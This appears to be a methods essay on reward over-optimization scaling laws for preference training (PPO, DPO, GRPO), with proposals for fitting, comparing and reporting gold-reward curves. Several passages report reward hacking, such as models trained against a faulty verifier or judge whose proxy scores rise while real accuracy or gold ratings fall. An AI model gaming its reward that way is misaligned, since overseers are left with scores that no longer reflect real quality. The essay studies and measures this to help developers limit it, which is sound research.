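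Optimizers that share a loss exponent may still produce different models. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured how the rank of a model's internal representations (roughly, the number of independent directions they use) scales. For one measure of rank, the exponents were 0.32 to 0.44 under AdamW and 0.80 to 1.02 under Muon across the learning rates tried, so tuning the learning rate did not close the gap. A coefficient that training methods share for loss may therefore differ between them for another outcome, such as gold reward.

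### Training far past the usual amount of data

The longest successful extrapolation was to a higher ratio of training tokens to parameters, with the training method unchanged. Researchers often fit scaling laws to models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers train small models on far more because small models are cheaper to run. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) tests whether the laws still hold at these higher ratios, using 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three datasets.

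"Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks" predicted the loss of two large runs by fitting laws to experiments that used 300 times less compute. One run trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the usual ratio of data to parameters, and the other trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the usual ratio. The study also used a power law to predict the two models' average error across downstream tasks from experiments with 20 times less compute. Average error is easier to predict than error on any one task, as the erratic individual tasks examined by Lourie and colleagues suggest.

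This is good evidence that a law can hold far from the conditions in which most people use it. But before predicting the large runs, the researchers had measured in small experiments how the ratio of data to parameters affected the loss. Someone who reuses the PPO curve for DPO has no such measurements of how changing the training method affects the curve.

### Gold-reward curves for newer methods

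Researchers have documented many cases in which the proxy reward rises while quality falls under newer training methods, but they have fitted few curves. No published study appears to fit the same gold-reward curve to both PPO and GRPO, or to use such fits to compare scalar reward models with rubrics or with judges that reason before giving a verdict.

The direction of the change is well supported. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models with GRPO against a faulty verifier, a program that accepts some wrong answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The direction was the same in all five seeds. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model judged answers to math problems. Without regularization, the scores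 it gave rose sharply during training, but accuracy on test problems peaked early.

Some studies of rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one, collect the kind of data needed to fit a curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both the training judge and a stronger judge score the model every 20 steps. It checks whether the two scores move apart, because a constant bias in either judge can't make one score rise while the other falls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three frontier models as its reference and compares four main runs that differ only in the training judge. Anyone with the saved models from such runs could measure KL divergence and fit both 2022 forms.

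*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports what it calls an over-optimization curve for a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO, but the curve has only three points, all from the first tenth of training. Accuracy falls from 50 to 44 to 33 percent, and with 84 test examples each value has a standard error of about 5 points. The points show no initial rise to fit, and fitting two coefficients to them would leave one degree of freedom. The reported KL values are also at most 0.007 nats. Training software often reports KL divergence per token, and if these values are per token, the total for a 500-token answer would be about 3.6 nats. A developer who compared the reported value directly with a KL budget from the 2022 curves could then be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

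*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training methods but does not fit a curve. It trains models that process images and text with GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and RLOO, on rewards that are easy to exploit. With 2-billion-parameter models, GRPO was far more resistant to exploitation than the other two. With 8-billion-parameter models, DAPO did about as well as GRPO, and RLOO was still much worse. A correction for switching from GRPO to DAPO, estimated on the small models, would therefore have been wrong for the larger ones.

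*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* studies judges that reason before answering and compares them with judges that answer immediately. Its models learn to write stories through online DPO, which samples fresh pairs of answers during training and has a judge pick the better one. In one run with a reasoning judge, the rating from that judge rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from a separate gold judge fell by 301. Across eight matched settings, gold ratings fell from their peak by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that answered immediately.

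The study uses the same form for both kinds of judge in its descriptive fit against model size. In this form, the gold rating grows with the logarithms of the sizes of the trained model and the judge. Averaged over each run's five best checkpoints, the rating rises by 176 points per doubling of the trained model's size with judges that answer immediately, and by 119 with reasoning judges. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the difference in slope can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The fit describes how good the models get at their best, but not how quickly they decline afterwards.

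*RePO* (2025) also reuses the 2022 work directly. It proposes a preference-training method that needs no reference model, so there is no starting model from which to calculate KL divergence. It instead defines d as the average margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers, replaces gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4, and reports an accurate fit. A good fit despite these changes to the method and both axes points to a flexible curve more than to a shared mechanism, as do Rafailov and colleagues' fits with two different KL divergences.

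### Why success with rising curves says little about the fall

The table shows how much the methods or regimes shared in the studies of loss and accuracy, and how far the held-out predictions went.

| Study | What varied | What was shared | Held-out extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Reinforcement learning recipe | Form | 2 times the compute |
| Cheng and colleagues | Training data | Neither form predicted best for both | Nearly 2 times the compute |
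| Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuning method | Form | 2 times the model size, 1.1 to 1.25 times the data |
| Volkova and colleagues | Optimizer | Form and exponents | From under 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters |
| *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* | Tokens per parameter | One law for all ratios | 300 times the compute |

In the successful cases, researchers measured each method or regime before predicting its larger runs. Volkova and colleagues shared the most between methods, but even they needed data from each optimizer to estimate its two factors. None of these studies predicted a new training method's results from another method's data alone.

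The curves also all improve steadily and then level off. Each shows either the loss that training reduces or the accuracy that it rewards, measured on fresh examples. These experiments left little room for a proxy reward to diverge from a gold reward, so they provide almost no evidence about β.

A curve that levels off could even be dangerous if a developer applied it to gold reward. A sigmoid could fit the quadratic form well up to its peak and would then predict a plateau, but the quadratic form falls after the peak and loses the entire gain by twice the distance at which it peaks.

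The optimizer results suggest trying to fit gold-reward curves by sharing the coefficient that sets the curve's shape across methods and refitting the ones that set its scale. In the family that contains both 2022 forms, γ sets the shape, and stretching either axis changes a and b but not γ. This approach requires the methods to have similar values of γ, but the values for best-of-n and PPO were apparently near 1 and near 0, respectively. Aouad and colleagues found one form for both best-of-n and exponential tilting, but it describes only the height of the peak. No one has yet measured whether GRPO, PPO and DPO have similar values of γ.

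## Statistical practice for reused curves

To find out whether PPO and DPO share a curve, researchers need an experiment designed for that question and a report detailed enough for others to check the answer. Many published scaling-law studies leave out the necessary detail. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, 45 of which fitted an equation. Only 28 described how they fitted it, and 17 released their measurements or trained models. Many didn't state how many data points they used for each fit. Those that did used between 4 and several hundred, mostly fewer than 50. The survey lists the 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues with 90 data points per curve and no stated fitting method.

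### Choosing the claim and its rivals

The first step is to write down which claim the experiment should support, because each claim needs different measurements. A researcher who picks the claim after seeing the results can pick whichever one happens to fit them.

The second step is to name the functional form and the alternatives to it. Scientists have skipped this step when reporting power-law distributions in data on subjects from earthquakes to book sales, often because the data looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested 24 of these data sets. They fitted a power law to each, generated artificial data from the fitted law, and checked whether the real data lay unusually far from the fit. Seven data sets failed this test, including those on earthquakes and forest fires.

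"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" compared the power law with alternatives on 24 data sets. The power law was truly convincing for only one of them, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The log-normal distribution, a common alternative, could be ruled out for only one of the 24.

Tests by Clauset and colleagues on artificial data support allowing "undecided" as a third verdict when comparing two distributions. When they always chose the better-fitting distribution, they were often wrong at moderate sample sizes. When they allowed "undecided", the error rate fell to a few per thousand. Their data sets had hundreds or thousands of observations, so a study with a dozen trained models will need the "undecided" verdict more often.

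The obvious rivals to a reused logarithmic form are the quadratic form and the family with the shape coefficient γ that contains both. The researcher should also include a simple baseline, such as assuming that the gold reward stays at its last measured value. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) used a similar baseline for pretraining loss, assuming that a large model would do no better than the best small one. This baseline had an average error of 18 percent, so a fitted law with an error of 15 percent would have added very little.

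The third step is to choose the held-out models before training anything. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) does this by model size, fitting one law to the smallest models in a family and checking it on the larger ones. For a gold-reward curve, the held-out models should be those at the largest d, since a developer would use the curve to predict damage there. The plan should also state how large an error would count as a failure.

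### Where to place the runs

The range of the data used to fit a curve can determine the optimum it predicts. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer refitted the Chinchilla law to subsets of existing training runs to find the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. At large budgets, the fitted optimum was below 18 when they kept only models with ratios of at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only those with ratios of at least 22. A curve fitted only to lightly trained preference models could misplace the peak in the same way.

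To tell two forms apart, a researcher should place runs where their best fits disagree most. In the earlier example, the true gain in win rate was d(0.10 − 0.05 log d), the researcher knew the starting model's win rate, and each model answered 256 prompts. The table shows four ways to place seven models. The second column gives the average difference in chi-squared between the quadratic form and the true logarithmic one.

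| Distances of the seven models | Average advantage of the true form | Chance that the wrong form fits better |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2.2 | 23% |
| Four at 1, two at 4, one at 7 | 4.4 | 15% |
| 1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7.1 | 9% |
| Four at 1, two at 6, one at 10 | 10.1 | 6% |

The last design distinguishes the logarithmic form from the quadratic about as well as evenly spaced models with 1,200 prompts each. It puts four models at d = 1 because the logarithmic curve rises faster at the start, and a precise measurement there shows the difference. Placing models much closer to the origin would be a mistake, because the logarithmic form has infinite slope at the origin and is unreliable near it for any method.

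That design has only three distinct distances, so any form with three coefficients can pass exactly through the averages, and the researcher could not tell whether both named forms were wrong. The third design has somewhat less power to separate the two forms but gives the researcher a better chance of noticing an unexpected shape.

Researchers can also choose runs one at a time. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a method that keeps several sets of coefficients that fit the existing runs. For each possible next run, it estimates how much the result would reduce uncertainty in the region to be predicted, including disagreement between those sets, and weighs that benefit against the run's cost. They tested the method on eight collections of finished experiments, revealing each result only after the method had selected that run. It was often nearly as accurate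 as a fit to all the runs while using about 10 percent of the training budget.

The method assumes that the functional form is correct, which a reuse study has to test. But the same idea works with rival forms. A researcher can fit each form to the first few runs, then train the next model at the distance where the forms' predictions differ most relative to the noise and the cost of the run.

The researcher controls d only indirectly, by choosing λ and the length of training, and then measures the KL divergence. A few early runs can show roughly which settings give which distances, but the fit should use the measured distances instead of the planned ones.

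### How many prompts and how many seeds

The number of prompts can be calculated in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, it becomes

n = 7.85 V/δ²,

where V is the variance, from one prompt to the next, of the difference between the two models' scores. In one of Miller's examples, V is 1/9, and detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions.

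Win rates are noisier. For two models that each win about half their comparisons, V is 0.5 if their results are uncorrelated across prompts and 0.35 if their correlation is 0.3. Detecting a drop of 5 points then takes about 1,570 prompts in the first case and 1,100 in the second. Rafailov and colleagues used 256 prompts in 2024, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of about 10 to 12 points between two individual models.

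The lower figures in each case assume a paired analysis, which takes the difference on each prompt before averaging. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends intervals on paired differences. Its software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

When prompts are scarce, the researcher can draw several answers to each one. In Miller's example with evenly spread question difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. Answers to the same prompt aren't independent, and neither are prompts from the same conversation or document. Treating related questions as independent made the standard error on one reading test too small by a factor of 3. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's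 behavior. For a gold-reward curve, lowering the temperature would also change the KL divergence.

A researcher doesn't have to fix the number of prompts at the start. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding samples until the interval reaches a width set in advance. This is safe because the stopping point doesn't depend on which form performs better. Stopping as soon as the preferred form performs better would bias the result.

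More prompts can't reduce the variation between training runs. If the true win rates of repeated runs with the same settings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a single run's measurement has a total error of about 3.7 points with 256 prompts, 2.5 points with 1,024, and 2 points with an unlimited number. After about 1,000 prompts, adding another seed usually reduces the error more than adding another thousand prompts.

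Researchers disagree about whether to repeat runs. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trains every model five times and averages the predictions. Choshen and colleagues consider it wasteful to repeat a run with different seeds. They recommend spending the money on models of different sizes, because each of those also uses a new seed. They estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models, and found that five models, which could be small, were usually a safe minimum for estimating a scaling law.

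Their advice suits their aim of predicting a loss to within several percent using an equation they had already accepted. A researcher testing the equation needs some repeats. If all the models are at different distances, an odd result might be noise or a sign that the curve has the wrong shape. Repeats measure the noise without assuming any curve. They also help with unlucky runs. Choshen and colleagues found that one model with anomalous results could spoil the fit, and that cross-validation, which predicts left-out data from the rest, failed to identify that model.

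Checkpoints can partly replace extra runs. Choshen and colleagues found that including them greatly improved predictions of the final loss, provided they dropped the earliest ones. For the OPT and Pythia model families, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens of training reduced errors from more than 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer found that checkpoints sometimes made their fits more stable, but the effect depended on other choices. Neither study examined preference training, where the curve along one run may differ from the curve across finished models.

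### Fitting the rivals on equal terms

Ordinary least squares treats every win rate as equally precise. With 256 prompts, though, the standard error is 3.1 points at a win rate of 50 percent and 1.4 points at 5 percent. A better method is to choose the coefficients that make the observed numbers of wins most likely. If a model wins w of n comparisons and the curve predicts a win rate of W, its contribution to the log-likelihood is

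w log W + (n − w) log(1 − W).

The curve must also stay between 0 and 1. One way to ensure this is to set W = σ(c + R(d)), where σ is the logistic function, c comes from the starting model's win rate, and R is the logarithmic form or a rival. On this scale, badly damaged models give less precise estimates. With 256 prompts, the standard error of c + R(d) is 0.13 at a win rate of 50 percent and 0.29 at 5 percent, so it is better to measure the decline while the model still wins a fair share of its comparisons.

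The log-likelihood covers only the noise from sampling prompts, so the fit also needs a random term for each run, shared by all of that run's checkpoints. If runs vary by 2 points and each model answers 1,024 prompts, leaving this term out makes the intervals almost 40 percent too narrow.

Rival forms should be compared on equal terms. If one has an intercept, the others should too, and the comparison should penalize extra free coefficients, for example by using AICc. The starting model's win rate should be measured with particular care because every form has to begin there. Measuring it on thousands of prompts requires no training, and in the earlier example, not knowing it made the two forms almost impossible to distinguish.

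The fitting procedure can also bias the result toward the old curve. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data from several starting points. Starting from the published coefficients gave nearly the original law, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a law with lower error. They report that most fitting methods move the coefficients only a short way from where they start. A researcher who starts a DPO fit at the PPO coefficients could therefore end up with similar coefficients even if others fit the DPO data better. For the two 2022 forms, ordinary least squares avoids this problem because it solves for the coefficients directly, but a fit with γ or a logistic function needs many starting points.

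After fitting a curve, the researcher can check its form by adapting the simulation test of Clauset and colleagues. The researcher generates a few thousand artificial experiments from the fitted curve, with realistic noise, and fits the same form to each. If fewer than one in ten fit at least as badly as the real data, the form is doubtful. Refitting each time is essential because the real curve was also fitted to its data. Passing doesn't confirm the form, since the test rarely rejects any form when the experiment is small.

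### Separate, shared and partly pooled coefficients

Researchers who fit curves for several training methods also have to decide how much the fits should share. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) describes three standard options. With complete pooling, all groups share one set of coefficients, while no pooling gives each group its own. Partial pooling lets the groups differ but assumes that their coefficients come from a common distribution, which pulls uncertain estimates toward the average. According to *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), this stabilizes the estimates when each group has few observations.

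Suppose earlier methods have an average γ of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between methods. Data from a new method give an estimate of 0.9, with a standard error of 0.4. Partial pooling weights each source by its precision, which gives a combined estimate of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.24. If the new data had a standard error of only 0.1, they would get more weight and the combined estimate would be 0.83.

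It is hard to estimate how much γ varies between training methods from only two of them. If γ is exactly 1 for best-of-n and 0 for PPO, the sample standard deviation is 0.71, but the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.3 to 23. Partial pooling across such different methods would therefore depend almost entirely on the researcher's prior assumptions. Partial pooling is more promising across versions of one method, or across model sizes within it, because there can be many groups.

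Choshen and colleagues tested a stronger kind of sharing, in which they took from earlier work the two coefficients for the effect of model size and estimated only the other three for each new model family. In the OLMo family, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model with an error below 1 percent. In the OPT family, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 15 percent when extrapolated from 30 billion parameters and by 37 percent when extrapolated from 8.7 billion.

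A developer with only the small OPT models could not have known which of these cases applied. A reuse study should therefore fit separate, shared and partly pooled coefficients and compare them on held-out models. In Volkova and colleagues' work, sharing exponents across optimizers passed such a test, even though it fitted the original data worse.

### What to report

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer propose a checklist that covers the equation, the training runs, data collection and the fitting procedure. It includes details that papers often omit, such as the number of checkpoints per model, any outliers removed, and the starting values of the fit. They support it with their own refits, in which every choice they examined affected the resulting law.

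The checklist has no questions about seeds or rival functional forms, so a report on a reused curve should add them. It should give the number of independent runs separately from the number of data points, so that readers don't mistake seven runs with five checkpoints each for 35 independent runs. It should also list every functional form the researcher tried, including those that failed, and explain how the KL divergence was estimated and whether it is a total per answer or an average per token.

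The raw data would fit in a small table with one row per model, listing λ, the seed, the training step, the KL divergence, the number of prompts and the number of wins. Any reader could then fit another curve. Such a table would make Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 comparison, which had no error bars, much easier to interpret.

Developers will mostly use the peak, so it needs its own interval. That interval can't be worked out from the separate intervals for α and β, because their errors are strongly correlated. A simple approach is to resample whole runs many times, refit the curve each time and take the middle 95 percent of the peaks. With very few runs, simulating new data from the fitted curve is more reliable. For some training methods, the curve barely declines within the measured range, so some refits will have a β of zero or less and no peak. The interval then has no upper limit, and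 researchers should report this instead of dropping those refits.

Researchers who predict outside the measured range should report the spread among near-optimal fits, and include other functional forms that the data haven't ruled out. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the spread among near-optimal fits can be very wide.

### What the extra work costs

The obvious objection is that training is expensive, but much of the procedure requires no additional training.

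| Improvement | Main cost |
|---|---|
| More seeds, more values of λ, runs past the peak | Training |
| More prompts, a precise win rate for the starting model | Generating and judging answers |
| Rival forms, intervals, simulated experiments, raw data | A little computing and staff time |

In the tests in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, refitting a law from 64 starting points took 1.1 seconds on average, even for laws with around 20 coefficients. Computing time is therefore not a good reason to leave out a rival functional form or an uncertainty interval.

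The objection does apply to seeds and runs past the peak, because a researcher with a fixed budget has to give something up to get them. If the 2024 study had used all 63 of its runs on one model size, it would have had 21 runs per loss, enough to repeat several settings and hold out others. But it would not have shown the large effect of model size.

### When a rough curve is enough

A rough curve is better than none for some decisions. Choshen and colleagues reviewed published comparisons of pretraining choices and found that losses differed by 4 to 50 percent, so they conclude that a scaling law with an error of up to 20 percent can still separate many of the options.

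A rough fit of a gold-reward curve is good enough for choosing a stopping point among models the developer has already measured, because the curve is flat near its peak. A rough fit can also help in planning an experiment, since a wrong guess wastes some runs but doesn't put a bad model into use.

A reused curve is not enough to set a budget for a method that nobody has measured, or to estimate the damage from exceeding that budget. If a decision depends on a prediction from such a curve, the developer has to do the training runs that test it or allow a large safety margin.

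### A plan for a new preference method

Suppose a developer wants to use the logarithmic form to predict how a new preference method's win rate declines past its peak. The developer refits α and β and extrapolates beyond the measured range. The starting model wins 45 percent of its comparisons with reference answers, measured on 10,000 prompts with a standard error of 0.5 points. A small pilot suggests that the gain in win rate is roughly d(0.10 − 0.05 log d) and that repeated runs vary by about 2 points.

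The developer plans twelve runs and evaluates each on 1,024 prompts. The developer uses nine for fitting, with four near d = 1, three near d = 4 and two near d = 7, and holds out the other three, near d = 10. Before training those three, the developer fits the logarithmic and quadratic forms to the first nine and records each form's prediction for the held-out runs. If the pilot curve is right, the average results would be as follows, with intervals that include the noise in the average of the three held-out runs.

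| | Logarithmic form | Quadratic form |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted peak, d | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| KL divergence at the peak, nats | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Predicted win rate at d = 10 | 30% | 12% |
| 95 percent interval for the held-out average | 22% to 38% | 1% to 24% |

The developer writes down in advance how to interpret the held-out average. An average of 30 percent would support the logarithmic form and count against the quadratic, while 12 percent would do the reverse. An average of 23 percent would rule out neither form, so the verdict would be "undecided", and 45 percent would contradict both.

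If the logarithmic form is correct, this plan has about an 85 percent chance of rejecting the quadratic on the held-out runs. With 256 prompts per run, the chance would fall to 53 percent, so the extra prompts are well worth using. If runs varied by 4 points instead of 2, the chance would be 42 percent, and unlimited prompts would raise it only to 48 percent, so the developer would need more seeds. The repeats among the first nine runs give an early estimate of the variation between runs, but with six degrees of freedom it could be wrong by a factor of about two.

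After the test, the developer can fit the curve family that includes γ to all twelve runs. The standard error of γ would be about 0.17, compared with 0.55 in the earlier example with seven evenly spaced models and 256 prompts. That is precise enough to distinguish 0 from 1 and to detect a value halfway between them.

The whole plan needs about 22,000 judged comparisons and 12 training runs. The 2024 study used about 9,000 comparisons, including those for its checkpoints, and seven runs for each combination of loss and model size. A developer who wants only a stopping point can skip the three runs at d = 10, because stopping at either fitted peak would give nearly the same win rate.
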